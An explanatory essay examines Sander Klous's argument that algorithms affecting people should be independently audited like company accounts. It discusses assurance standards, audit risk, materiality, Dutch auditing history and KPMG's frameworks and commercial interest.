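# Sander Klous's case for auditing algorithms

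## Sander Klous and the basics of auditing

Sander Klous, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG and a professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that algorithms that affect people's lives need an independent check, much as company accounts do. An outside professional would examine how an organisation develops and uses such an algorithm and publish a conclusion that the public could rely on.

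Klous has in mind software that helps decide who gets a loan, what diagnosis a doctor makes or which stories appear in a news feed. Some of this software follows rules written by a programmer. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data during training, and even its developers may struggle to explain a given result. In *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader* (2017), a paper about data analysis at tax authorities, Klous pointed out that citizens often cannot tell for themselves whether an analysis is sound. He proposed that third parties check what organisations report about their analyses, as auditors check annual accounts. *In algorithms we trust* (2018), which Klous wrote with his KPMG colleague Frank van Praat, turned this comparison into a model for auditing algorithms.

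### How a financial audit works

A company's managers know far more about its finances than the people who lend it money or buy its shares. The managers draw up the annual accounts, and they have obvious reasons to make them look good. An independent auditor checks the accounts against rules on what they must contain and how to value each item, and then signs an opinion. Investors and banks rely on that opinion without repeating the auditor's work. In van Praat and Klous's example, a job seeker who looks up a firm before an interview also relies on it, though she needs much less precision than an investor does.

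Accountants call the general form of this service "assurance". An independent professional states a conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets set criteria. The *Glossary* (2009) of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international rules, adds that the conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party" in how the subject matter measures up against those criteria. For company accounts, management is the responsible party and outsiders are the intended users.

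The definition is not limited to money. The IAASB has a separate standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, and an opinion on an algorithm would naturally fall under it.

The criteria are the requirements the auditor tests against, and the auditor cannot give an opinion without them. Accounting has many such criteria, but anyone who asks an auditor whether an algorithm is "fair" must first define "fair" and specify how to measure it.

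The IAASB describes two levels of assurance in its *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022). In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as the yearly audit of accounts, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example that the accounts give a true and fair view. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, much of it enquiries and comparisons of figures, and accepts a higher risk. The practitioner then concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the report is wrong. Neither level is a guarantee. Camfferman and Gold (2020) point out in *Het is tijd om de accountantsnormen kritisch tegen het licht te houden* that even in a full audit, no auditor can find every fraud or be a hundred percent certain that the accounts contain no errors.

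### Auditing a result and auditing the controls behind it

An auditor can either test the result directly or test the company's controls, which are measures that prevent or detect errors. Testing the result could mean drawing two hundred invoices and checking that each appears in the accounts for the right amount. Controls include a rule that a second employee must approve every large payment, or a review before a new model goes live. In his slides *Trusted Analytics*, Klous writes that auditors examine the "design, implementation and effectiveness" of controls. They check whether a control would catch the error if people followed it, whether it is actually in place, and whether it worked throughout the period.

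A simple formula connects the two approaches:

*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts with a serious error in them. The error has to arise (inherent risk), the company's controls have to miss it (control risk), and the auditor's tests have to miss it too (detection risk). Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and assumes that an error is certain to arise. If the controls miss half of all errors, the auditor's tests may miss no more than one in ten, since 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the controls miss only one in five, the tests may miss one in four, so the auditor can do fewer of them. Auditors mostly grade these risks as high or low instead of calculating them, but the logic is the same, and good controls make an audit cheaper. Nart Wielaard, a business writer and Klous's regular co-author,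 wrote in the accountants' magazine that the formula suits algorithms perfectly well (*Wie controleert het algoritme*, 2017). That seems right as a way of organising one's thoughts, but it is harder to see how an auditor would estimate the inherent risk of a kind of system that has existed for only a few years.

An audit of accounts may draw on both approaches but ends in an opinion on the result, while other engagements end in an opinion on the controls alone. Van Praat and Klous mention an example that is already common, the ISAE 3402 statement, which covers the controls at a firm that does work for other firms.

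This difference matters a great deal for algorithms. "This system turns down equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate" is a claim about a result. "The bank tests for such differences before every release and acts on what it finds" is a claim about controls. The second claim can be true while the first is false, for example, if the bank tested for the wrong thing. Van Praat and Klous built their 2018 model mainly on controls.

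### Accountants and IT auditors in the Netherlands

Auditing as a profession began in nineteenth-century Britain, where independent experts examined companies' books on behalf of shareholders. Camfferman and Gold, both professors at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describe how it developed in the Netherlands. Dutch accountants founded their first association in 1895. For some seventy years afterwards, no law regulated the profession or required audits, though they gradually became normal for large companies. Parliament regulated accountants in the 1960s and made audits compulsory from the early 1970s, but still did not define a good audit. The association had deliberately never written audit rules, because its members considered planning and conducting an audit a matter of professional judgement. Its successor began to codify rules only in the mid-1970s. The financial markets regulator,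 the AFM, has supervised audit firms since 2006, and in its reports since 2011 it has repeatedly found audits that fell short of the standards.

This history supports Klous's case in one respect. Before 1970 the Netherlands had hardly any rules on the content of annual accounts, so auditors checked only whether the figures fitted at least one of many acceptable methods. They did useful work with these loose criteria, and auditors of algorithms might do the same. But the Dutch profession took most of a century to get from its first association to compulsory audits and written standards, and the regulator still finds fault with the work.

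Two older bodies merged in 2013 to form the NBA, the association of accountants. It has over 22,000 members, according to its *English information*, including internal auditors and accountants in management as well as those who audit company accounts. NOREA is the association of IT auditors, who examine information systems and the controls around them rather than company accounts. It is much smaller, with about two thousand members according to the trade magazine Computable. IT auditors founded it in 1992 to give their field a professional qualification, according to a strategy paper by NOREA (2016). Those who qualify carry the letters RE after their names.

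IT auditing grew out of financial auditing. According to *Computable*, the first IT auditors collected information from computer systems so that an accountant could audit the accounts. Later they also judged computer centres and information systems in their own right, but in an audit of accounts they still look only at the systems that bear on the accounts. NOREA thinks this is too narrow a basis for judging how an organisation manages its IT. *Wat voegt een IT-auditverklaring toe* (2021), an article in *Accountant*, describes NOREA's proposed remedy, a separate IT audit statement. An audit of accounts could also miss algorithms that may change a person's life but barely affect the accounts, such as software that selects welfare recipients for inspection.

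### Klous's career and KPMG's interest

Klous came to auditing from physics. He earned his doctorate in high-energy physics in 2005 with a thesis on an experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He told Schenk (2016), in *Bijna mijn hele team komt van Nikhef*, that at ATLAS, another CERN experiment, he was responsible for the system that collected the data and separated the interesting events from the noise. He had led KPMG's big data service since 2010, and at the time of the interview about fifteen of the twenty people on his team came, like him, from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics. He also described research that he called trusted analytics. As an example, he asked how you know that your navigation system is giving you the fastest route and not sending you past the petrol station that sponsors the map.

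From May 2014 to April 2024, Klous held a chair in big data ecosystems for business and society at the University of Amsterdam's science faculty. The university's register entry, *Prof. dr. S. Klous*, lists the chair as unpaid and sponsored. Since May 2024 he has been professor of AI for Auditing in the faculty of economics and business.

The name of the new chair covers both the use of AI to perform audits and the auditing of AI. Klous's case for assurance concerns only the second. He sees the most promise for AI as an audit tool in sustainability reporting, because a company's statement on human rights takes more interpretation than the figures on a balance sheet (Wielaard, 2025, *Een langzaam ontluikende liefde*). The two subjects do overlap. Klous's KPMG colleague Marcel Boersma needed a few years to get a fairly simple AI tool onto the list of approved audit procedures, partly because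 he had to show that it worked and was free of bias. An auditor of someone else's algorithm would ask for much the same evidence.

KPMG sells the service that Klous advocates. In June 2018 he told SmartHealth, a Dutch site on health technology, that KPMG was increasingly providing assurance on algorithms, comparable to its audits of accounts. Van Praat was then leading the development of those services, and he now heads the firm's Responsible AI team. In *KPMG and AI4FinTech launch collaboration for AI and accountancy research* (2025), the University of Amsterdam announced that KPMG would contribute €100,000 a year for five years to a research programme. Klous is the programme's scientific director, and its findings will be published.

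Klous has been open about this interest. He ended his 2017 paper by saying that society and accountants both had the most to gain from such checks. A commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the steps that rest on professional judgement, such as how many algorithms need an audit and who is fit to perform one, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since the company they audit pays them. In his slides, Klous puts independence first among the challenges in auditing AI.

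### Blind and informed trust

The proposal's ideas about trust come from a book Klous wrote with Wielaard, *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving* (2017), published in English as *Building trust in a smart society* (2018). Much of it is about organisations in general. Klous and Wielaard recommend that organisations become "MAD" (modular, agile and decentralised), following principles borrowed from software development. The second half applies these principles to trust and to the supervision of algorithms, and offers accountancy as a model.

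In his 2017 article, Wielaard set out the central distinction between blind and informed trust. Someone who drinks a carton of milk without asking how the dairy produced it shows blind trust, while an investor who studies a company before buying its shares shows informed trust. According to Klous's slides, blind trust is based on reputation, brand and experience, and informed trust on transparency and expertise.

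Wielaard argues that after the financial crisis, banks tried to win people back almost entirely through informed trust, by publishing more information, and failed. Most customers want to trust their bank blindly and don't want complicated explanations. He thinks extra information tends to make people more suspicious, and he calls transparency a dramatically bad medicine for distrust.

The evidence for this is thin. People had good reasons to distrust banks after 2008, and disclosure may have failed to help because of what the banks had done, regardless of how it usually affects trust. Trust in algorithms also moves in both directions. KPMG surveys the Dutch about it every year. Its *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2023* reported a fall, and the 2024 edition reported a rise.

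Klous told SmartHealth that he strongly favours maximum transparency about how algorithms work, and that AI must not be a black box. This is compatible with the book's position, although the two sound like opposites, if an expert sees everything and forms an informed judgement, and the public trusts the expert more or less blindly. Audits of accounts work this way, and this is probably the best reading of what Klous wants. The scheme therefore depends on whether people trust auditors.

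In the book, Klous and Wielaard give a second answer to who should do the checking, which they call the million eyes principle. Many outsiders do it instead of a central body, much as Wikipedia's volunteers correct one another's entries. Wielaard's example is CivicScape, which makes software that predicts where crime will occur. When accused of discrimination, the company published its algorithm for anyone to inspect. Wielaard suggests that accountants could direct such checking, working with subject specialists.

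Rachel Botsman, who wrote *Who Can You Trust?*, disagreed when Wielaard put these ideas to her. She shares his doubts about transparency, but she expects trust between strangers to come more from new technology on platforms than from crowds of inspectors. She said accountants belong to a system of institutional trust that people have stopped believing in, and she saw no role for them in judging the ethics or intentions of algorithms.

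Wielaard replied with the case of Kaspersky, a Russian security company under suspicion of government interference, which had announced that it would let outside specialists examine its source code and show customers their findings. The example suggests work for accountants, but it looks much more like an ordinary audit than like Wikipedia, because a limited number of experts report to people who cannot check the code themselves. Any reader can correct a wrong date in an encyclopedia, but few people can find a flaw in a trained model, and even fewer have access to its data. Rob Heinsbroek, who reviewed the book in *Accountant* in 2018, found it readable but very optimistic. He noted drily that its solution would please the magazine's readers, who would still have something to do in the future.

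The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, known for her criticism of harmful scoring systems, wrote the book's foreword, and she is more specific about what a check should involve. Her example is an American system for rating teachers that did little better than chance. Schools dismissed teachers based on its scores. She would have wanted someone to check that its data were clean and sufficient, that small changes in the assumptions did not greatly change the scores, that the scores agreed with an independent and reliable assessment of the same teachers, and that the system improved teaching. These checks all test the system and its effects, so an auditor who examined only the school district's controls could have skipped all four.

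## The argument from audited accounts to audited algorithms

Klous made the case for independent checks in *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader*, which he very probably wrote for a meeting at the Dutch parliament. In February 2017 the television programme Zembla had accused the tax authority's data analysis department of poor data security and of making untrue claims about the revenue its work would bring in, according to a letter from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2017). The finance committee of the lower house later scheduled a meeting with experts for 4 July. In *Verzoek om toestemming deelname vertegenwoordigers Belastingdienst aan het rondetafelgesprek*, the committee's clerk, Berck (2017), listed separate sessions for academics, business and the tax authority. The WRR (2017), a council that advises the government, wrote a note specifically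 for that meeting. Klous does not state the occasion for his paper, but it dates from the same year and he ends it by urging the tax authority to take the lead.

The 2018 article by van Praat and Klous added most of the detail on method. Together the two texts make an argument with four premises:

1. Citizens cannot check for themselves whether an algorithm that affects them is sound.
2. No single regulator can check all these algorithms either.
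3. Organisations should therefore report on the algorithms they use, and independent third parties should verify the reports. This arrangement can grow with the number of algorithms, and it puts the cost on those who benefit from them.
4. Auditors are suited to this work, because they already have a method for it and a public role.

### Why citizens and regulators need help

Klous illustrates the citizen's position with a patient whose doctor consults decision software and a job applicant whom a recruiter finds or misses using an algorithm. Both can only hope that the software works properly, partly because they lack the expertise to check it. Even with that expertise, an applicant would see only the decision about herself and could not tell from it whether the system treats women worse than men.

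Publishing an algorithm's code would do little for a taxpayer it has picked out for inspection. In *Menselijke grip op algoritmen*, Middendorp (2019), a member of parliament for the liberal party VVD, argued against compulsory full disclosure because companies have trade secrets, people could use the information to evade government checks, and the code of an AI system reveals little anyway. He preferred to give citizens tools, such as apps that show which algorithms are at work on a phone, ratings and quality marks. These might help someone choose between two products, but they do nothing for the taxpayer, who cannot switch to another tax authority. Somebody also still has to decide which products deserve a quality mark.

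Klous wrote that one central regulator could hardly carry out such a massive task, and Middendorp thought that assessing every algorithm in advance would take an enormous staff. That is surely true, but nobody needs to check every algorithm. Klous thinks that some matter far more than others, and a well-funded regulator might cope with a short list of dangerous ones.

One compromise is to supervise algorithms the way company accounts are supervised. The regulator AFM inspects a sample of auditors' files rather than auditing companies itself. Its inspections covered a little over 300 files in about ten reports between 2007 and 2019. Middendorp proposed something similar for algorithms. Organisations would report on their high-risk algorithms, outside parties such as accountants would check their work, and a public regulator for algorithms would oversee the system. Klous also called for government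 supervision in 2017, so he is best read as proposing private auditors in addition to a regulator.

### Who reports and who pays

Klous modelled the reporting on a duty to report data breaches, which the Netherlands had introduced for organisations the year before. The enforcer no longer has to find every offence, because the organisation has to come forward. Each organisation has relatively little to do and bears the cost of looking after data from which it profits. Klous expected the standard to expand gradually from careful handling of data to sound analysis. He acknowledged that people had questioned the duty's effectiveness from the start and proposed third-party checks on the reports as the logical next step.

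The comparison works well for the division of labour but less well for what there is to report. A data breach is an event, and an organisation that discovers one knows what it has to disclose. A bank whose model turns down reliable borrowers may never find out, because it never sees whether they would have repaid their loans. An auditor who only checked that the bank had honestly reported the problems it knew about would also miss this problem.

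Putting the cost on the organisation also means that it pays its own auditor. Lukkezen (2020), editor-in-chief of the economics journal *ESB*, recalled that the AFM had blamed commercial pressure for substandard audits as early as 2014, and that the NBA had reached the same conclusion. The pressure on an auditor of algorithms could be worse. Large companies are legally required to have their accounts audited, so they can only switch auditors, but a company can stop having its algorithm audited altogether where no law requires it.

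KPMG's own record is relevant to this argument. In April 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, fined KPMG's Dutch audit firm $25 million for cheating in internal exams, the largest penalty the regulator had imposed. According to the PCAOB (2024), hundreds of staff shared exam questions or answers for compulsory courses, including those on professional ethics and independence, between 2017 and 2022. Those involved included the head of assurance, who sat on the management board. The firm told the regulator that it had not known about the cheating before a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. That was false, because members of its management and supervisory boards had already taken part. KPMG settled without admitting or denying the findings.

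The case did not involve a client putting pressure on an auditor, and the PCAOB's announcement does not mention Klous or any work on algorithms. But Klous had written in 2017 that the role calls for an organisation that will not damage its position of public trust under any circumstances. The exams were also a control, in the auditor's sense. KPMG held them and staff passed them, so someone who checked only that the training records were complete would have found nothing wrong, yet for five years the exams did not reliably show who knew the rules.

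### What the public expects from an auditor

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what it actually guarantees. When Middendorp's plan set off a debate in 2019, Marcel Pheijffer, a professor and persistent critic of the profession, warned that audits of algorithms could create a new gap. A customer who hears that an auditor has approved a bank's lending model will probably assume that the model is fair, even if the auditor checked only that the bank followed its procedures. Klous and Mona de Boer of the accounting firm PwC took the other side. They wanted accountants to have a role, but only once a test framework existed, a condition meant to prevent the gap. Wielaard, who is not a neutral party, summarised the debate in *Accountant* (2019) and concluded that the experts disagreed.

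The condition is sensible, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Company accounts have had detailed rules for decades, and the expectation gap is still there. In 2019 KPMG itself told a government committee that it was trying to narrow the gap by being more open about what auditors do. Pheijffer (2020), in *Accountants*, quoted that statement with some irritation. He wanted accountants to stop using the term "expectation gap" because he thought it distracted from a "performance gap" between what the rules require of auditors and what auditors deliver. A committee that monitors the profession had found that regulators judged more than 30 percent of inspected audit files inadequate. The firms' internal reviewers had often approved files that the AFM then failed.

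An inadequate file shows only that the auditor had not done enough to support the opinion, and the accounts may still have been right. But such files are a poor record for a profession that wants to take on a harder subject. Pheijffer's two complaints are both covered by a rule he quoted from Limperg, who wrote in 1933 that an auditor must not disappoint the expectations he raises in a sensible layman, and must not raise greater expectations than his work justifies. A test framework can help auditors of algorithms avoid promising too much, but it can't make them do the work well.

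Pheijffer also doubted that accountants had the skills. He asked, rhetorically, which of the official requirements for their training covered algorithms and in how much depth. Vaassen, a professor who sat on the committee that sets those requirements, was unsure whether auditing an algorithm was a job for an accountant or for a specialist in technology and data. Pieter de Kok, whose firm Coney was a pioneer of data-driven audits, said that only a handful of accountants really understood machine learning. Wielaard had already offered an answer in 2017, noting that accountants bring in specialists in many other fields. But if specialists do most of the testing, the accountant mainly contributes independence rules and a procedure for weighing evidence, both of which other organisations could adopt.

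Organisations other than accounting firms already help check AI developers. METR, a non-profit, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, have both tested leading companies' models.

KPMG's surveys show strong Dutch support for oversight of algorithms, but much less for having accountants provide it. In 2019 the firm questioned about 1,100 people, and 93 percent of those with an opinion thought oversight necessary, whether by the government or by an independent third party. In later surveys KPMG also asked who should provide it. In December 2024, 85 percent of 1,006 respondents wanted oversight. Asked who should provide it, 30 percent chose regulators, 24 percent the government, 18 percent a new ministry for digital affairs and 16 percent third parties such as an accountant. In its commentary KPMG grouped regulators and accountants as "third parties" and wrote that a large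 part of the public favoured them, which makes accountants look more popular than they were.

The next survey, KPMG's *Nationale onderzoek AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), had 1,013 respondents in October 2025. Four in five wanted oversight, and 71 percent of these chose regulators. Respondents could now pick several answers, but fewer than half picked independent third parties. Another result gives Klous's case more support, with more than 80 percent agreeing that the law should require organisations to have their AI systems checked regularly for reliability and fairness.

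Average trust rose from 5.3 out of 10 in 2024 to 5.8. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later survey left out people who had never heard of AI and asked about "AI" where earlier ones had asked about "algorithms". But the change of sample can hardly explain the whole rise. About 11 percent of people were left out, and they would have had to give an average score of about 1.3 to bring the overall average down to 5.3. KPMG suggested that better models and growing familiarity might explain the rise, and did not mention audits. Trust can evidently grow without the assurance that Klous thinks it needs, although people may come to trust systems that don't deserve it.

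### Materiality

Auditors look for errors that could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, rather than for every error. They set the threshold for such errors, called materiality, when they plan the audit. It depends on the company's revenue, type of business and position in society, among other things, and it determines how much testing the auditors do.

Van Praat and Klous want the potential impact of an algorithm to play this part. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences calls for a much stricter audit than one that recommends films on Netflix. The number of people affected also matters. A false story in one person's Facebook feed may do little harm, but the algorithm that selected it shapes how hundreds of millions of people see the world.

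This is a good way to decide which algorithms to audit and how thoroughly. It helps less in deciding whether a particular flaw is too large. An auditor of accounts can add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold of, say, one million euros, but the severity of an algorithm's errors and the number of people affected have no common unit. If a lender's model wrongly rejects only 0.5 percent of applicants, the flaw could still be material if nearly all of them belong to one small immigrant community.

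Van Praat and Klous also quietly change whose interests count. In accounts, materiality depends on what matters to readers, such as an investor who might have sold her shares if she had known the true figures. For algorithms, van Praat and Klous consider the effect on the person being judged, such as a defendant, who doesn't read an audit report before the algorithm rates him. That seems right, but it means auditors' long experience of what matters to investors is of limited use.

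### The three lines model

Large organisations commonly divide the control of risk into three lines. The first is the business unit, which takes the risks and has to manage them. The second is made up of risk and compliance specialists, who oversee the business unit. The third is made up of internal auditors, who check whether the other two do their work. External auditors base their opinion largely on how well this system functions. If the risk specialists do a good job, external auditors can rely on their work instead of building a separate control system.

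For algorithms, van Praat and Klous put data analysts and programmers in the first line, specialists in matters such as security, privacy and ethics in the second, and auditors in the third. They think the hardest part is connecting the developers with the risk specialists. Developers organise their work around testing, data management and software architecture, while risk specialists organise theirs around the kinds of harm they want to prevent. A privacy specialist may hand the developers a list of requirements that matches nothing in their daily work, and the developers will treat it as paperwork.

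Van Praat and Klous want a single framework of controls that developers carry out as part of their normal work. They borrow the idea from banks, which learned to use one control to meet several overlapping sets of legal requirements. For example, developers may already test each new version of a model on data it has not seen. If they also break the results down by sex and age, a specialist concerned about discrimination can use the same test. Van Praat and Klous warn that an extra layer of bureaucracy would do far more damage in software development than in yearly financial audits, because developers change their software so quickly.

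They are probably right about where the difficulty lies, at least in a large company. A small firm may have no risk specialists whose work an auditor can rely on, so the auditor must test much more. This weakens Klous's claim that the effort for each organisation is small.

### What counts as an error

A numerical example is the easiest way to judge Wielaard's claim that the audit risk formula suits algorithms. The auditor in the earlier example can accept a one in ten chance that their own tests miss an error (0.05 = 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1). For invoices, this determines how many to check. If 5 percent of the invoices are wrong, a random sample of 45 has about a one in ten chance of containing none of the wrong ones (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10).

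Suppose that a lender's model rejects 25 percent of women and 20 percent of equally creditworthy men. The auditor has to compare the two rates, because no single rejection is wrong in the way an invoice can be. To keep the chance of missing this difference at 10 percent, with the customary 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly 1,500 applications from each sex. A system that logs every decision can easily supply them. The formula therefore still works, but it only gives the number of applications to check. Someone first has to decide that a difference in rejection rates is an error.

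Auditors check accounts against accounting rules. Van Praat and Klous use the example of a navigation system to show how auditing an algorithm differs. The system needs valid map data, a reliable route calculation and results that serve the driver's interests. An auditor could check the map and the calculation much as one checks a ledger. To judge whether the results serve drivers' interests, the auditor has to know whether drivers want the fastest route, the cheapest or one that avoids residential streets.

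Their other example is SABRE, a system owned by American Airlines that travel agents used from the 1970s to book flights. Critics complained that it could favour the airline. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told a Senate hearing that giving his own company an advantage was the main purpose of having such a system, so by the airline's standards the software was working correctly.

Botsman had such cases in mind when she denied that accountants could judge the ethics and intentions of algorithms. Wielaard replied that accountants could organise checks by many outside experts, but this doesn't really answer her objection, because the experts would also need a standard to judge by. Klous's 2017 paper contains a better answer. He wrote that third parties should determine whether analyses stay within the norms that society sets, which leaves others to set the norms. If a rule requires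 booking systems to list flights by price, an auditor can test whether SABRE does so without forming any opinion of Crandall's motives. Where no such rule exists, Botsman's objection still holds. Van Praat and Klous concede that society's values for algorithms are far from clear, and they expect that courts will have to set many of the limits case by case.

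## What an algorithm would be audited against

Klous wanted third parties to judge whether analyses stay within society's norms, but someone has to turn those norms into criteria before an auditor can begin. The IAASB's standard for assurance on matters other than accounts requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent conclusions. "The lending model must be fair" is too vague to be reliable, so an auditor would need a criterion such as "The model may not reject creditworthy women more than two percentage points more often than creditworthy men", which is reliable even if people disagree about the two-point limit.

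There were hardly any criteria of the second kind for algorithms when Klous made his proposal, and there are still few. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which proposes AI audits modelled on financial auditing, auditors who check AI for compliance or assurance have almost no agreed procedures or standards.

### Faultless, or as good as the official

In the NBA's *Wat als auditors een rol gaan spelen bij het temmen van algoritmes?* (2020), specialists from the four largest accounting firms, together with Wielaard, asked whether an algorithm must be faultless or only do at least as well as the official whose decisions it takes over. They compared this with self-driving cars, where society could insist on perfect safety or accept a car that causes far fewer accidents than human drivers. They did not choose between the two standards, but they warned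 that an audit must never suggest complete certainty, since officials make mistakes too.

"As good as the official" is the more realistic standard, but it is harder to apply than it looks because the auditor needs to know how often officials make mistakes, and an agency may never have measured this. The agency could find out by asking several experienced officials to decide a sample of old cases again, but this takes time and only works if they mostly agree.

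The pattern of errors also matters. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 4 percent of benefit applications and an algorithm wrongly refuses 3 percent. Officials differ, so if one wrongly refuses an applicant with two part-time jobs, another may approve the application. The algorithm may refuse every such applicant every time, leaving them worse off than before even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

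The specialists also observed that firms were already performing the first audits of algorithms and so setting a de facto norm. This is a little worrying, because an auditor who chooses the criteria and then charges for the test has a reason to choose criteria that clients can meet. The NBA paper's remedy is a continuing dialogue about what people expect of algorithms, since expectations differ between people and change over time. That may well help, but somebody still has to set a threshold.

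### Klous's five themes

Klous's first answer, in *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader*, was five themes that determine whether society trusts data analysis: cyber security, IT controls, data governance, software quality and ethics. If a tax authority used software to select returns for inspection, the first four themes would cover whether outsiders can access the data, who can change the software, whether staff may use the data for this purpose, and whether the program does what its designers intended. Ethics would cover whether the selection is acceptable at all, for example if it takes nationality into account.

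Klous wrote that standards for all five themes, including ethics, already existed to a large extent, and that it was "only" a matter of combining them with the right focus. The quotation marks are his, so he presumably did not think it would be easy. But he went on to say that work was still needed, partly through public dialogue, on how to explain advanced algorithms and how to test whether algorithms respect society's norms and values. This takes back most of his claim about ethics.

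Klous's case was well supported on cyber security, because many organisations already used the international standard ISO 27001. But there was no standard for judging whether software had selected a taxpayer fairly.

Klous also wrote that every incident with data analysis in recent years could be traced to at least one of the five themes. Almost any incident could be, because almost anything objectionable counts as a matter of ethics. The list can help ensure that an audit leaves nothing out, but it is too general to test an algorithm against.

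### KPMG's AI in Control

In February 2019 KPMG launched AI in Control, a set of methods for governing and assessing AI systems. According to insideHPC's *KPMG Launches Framework to Help Businesses Gain Greater Confidence* (2019), Klous was its global lead. Cathy O'Neil welcomed the launch. She had written the foreword to Klous's book, and her auditing firm was working with KPMG.

The framework initially had four objectives: integrity, explainability, fairness and agility. By June, KPMG had replaced agility with resilience. This was better for the public, because agility mainly benefits the organisation that runs the system, while resilience matters to anyone who depends on it. *Controlling AI* (Sokalski, Klous and Chandrasekaran, 2019) called the four objectives "trust anchors" and treated governance separately, as the way an organisation secures all four. Klous led the service and co-wrote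 the paper, but it is unclear how much of the framework's detail is his.

Sokalski and colleagues suggested controls for each anchor but did not specify what evidence an auditor should collect, so the examples of evidence below are only plausible ones.

| Heading | Meaning | Example of a control | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model rests on suitable data and sound development, and later changes do not defeat its purpose | Developers verify that each change still serves the original goal | A log of changes, with test results and approvals |
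| Explainability | People can understand why the model gave a particular result | Staff use a technique such as LIME, which estimates which inputs mattered most in a single decision | Explanations for a sample of rejected applications |
| Fairness | The model is as free from bias as possible and stays that way | Developers check whether an input such as postcode stands in for ethnicity or income | The results of the check and a record of what the developers did about them |
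| Resilience | The model withstands attacks and copes with faulty data | The organisation restricts and monitors access to the model | Access logs and reports of simulated attacks |
| Governance | Someone is accountable for every model | Management appoints an owner for each model | A list of models and owners, with the decisions each owner signed |

These headings are good prompts for an auditor, but they don't meet the IAASB's requirement of reliability. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a model is "as free from bias as possible", because neither the phrase nor the controls include a limit on acceptable bias. Sokalski and colleagues themselves called explainability subjective.

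The framework goes further than the 2018 model by van Praat and Klous, which relied mainly on controls. KPMG offered to evaluate the design, implementation and operation of individual algorithms as well as to test the controls around them. It also offered to design those controls, and a firm that designed and tested controls for the same client would be judging its own work.

### The Amsterdam project

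KPMG's public example was a system the City of Amsterdam used to handle complaints about public spaces. When a resident reports a problem, such as rubbish on the street, the system uses machine learning to identify the type of problem and the department that should deal with it. The city also planned to let the system set priorities. insideHPC described the risk of the system learning misleading patterns from data such as the location of a problem. For instance, if the city had responded faster to some neighbourhoods in the past, a system that learned priorities from the city's records might continue to favour them.

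Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, said that the city wanted a partner to help develop a "screening method to verify and approve these algorithms". In its 2020 paper, the NBA described Amsterdam as having started to audit algorithms. KPMG describes its work more modestly, writing that its methods helped to identify the risks in designing and delivering the algorithms, and that it developed a governance framework. It mentions neither an assurance opinion nor a published report on the system. The project therefore looks like advice, with no conclusion for outsiders such as residents or the city council.

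Amsterdam's public algorithm register has an entry for what appears to be the same system. According to the entry, the software splits each report into separate words. The city does not release the training data, because people may have typed personal details into the free text field.

This is an example of the problem Klous wants auditors to solve. A resident can learn roughly how the system works but cannot find out whether it works equally well for everyone. For example, a system that relies on words might send reports in poor Dutch to the wrong department more often than other reports. An auditor with access to the data could measure this if the city first decided how large a difference it would tolerate. The city was still developing its control framework for algorithms in October 2023, according to the municipal government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

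### Criteria chosen for each audit

KPMG has continued to revise its headings. *Deploying trustworthy AI*, its 2025 guide to risks and controls, replaces the four anchors with ten pillars: transparency, explainability, accountability, data integrity, reliability, security, safety, privacy, sustainability and fairness. The British edition (2026) keeps the ten. KPMG in the Netherlands also works with nine dimensions of governance, which include strategy and "Craftsmanship & Culture". In its description of its Dutch services, KPMG still lists as open three questions that auditors of company accounts seldom have to ask: which criteria matter to the audience, which audit standards apply and what level of assurance is possible.

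*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article presenting KPMG's audit approach, defends this flexibility. It argues that auditors should not wait for a complete standard, and that they can choose criteria to suit each system and use their professional judgement. For a fictional lender called SmartLoan, the article selects fairness, reliability and security. A system that recommends films would need different criteria, and explainability would matter less for it.

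One set of criteria cannot fit every algorithm, just as accounting rules treat a bank differently from a shop. But a standard-setter writes the accounting rules, while the auditor of an algorithm would select the criteria for each job, probably in consultation with the client. SmartLoan might get a favourable opinion on fairness while a competitor got one on security alone, and a borrower who saw both opinions, each from a reputable auditor, could not easily tell how little they had in common.

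The Compact article acknowledges the risk of inconsistency and recommends that organisations adopt recognised frameworks, explain how they chose their criteria and involve people from several disciplines. One such framework is ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to the article, however, neither this standard nor ISO 42006, which sets requirements for those who audit against it, covers assurance on an individual system. A certificate under ISO 42001 would show that SmartLoan manages its AI in an orderly way, but not whether its model rejects the right people.

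### Guidance from the NBA and others

The NBA's *AI in control* (2024) has the same name as KPMG's framework but is a separate guide by an NBA task force. It covers six areas: objectives, governance, risk assessment, risk control, development and implementation, and monitoring and evaluation. These follow the steps an organisation takes to manage a system, while KPMG's anchors are mostly qualities the system should have.

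The guide consists mainly of questions, such as whether the developers kept the training data separate from the test data, whether two people have to approve changes to the most important settings, and whether the organisation has entered the system in a register. One of its examples is software that processes purchase invoices, often with more than 95 percent accuracy. The task force suggests that a person should decide before the software uses a new ledger account or accepts a new supplier. This is sensible because the software has the least data on new suppliers, and a fraudster may well pose as one.

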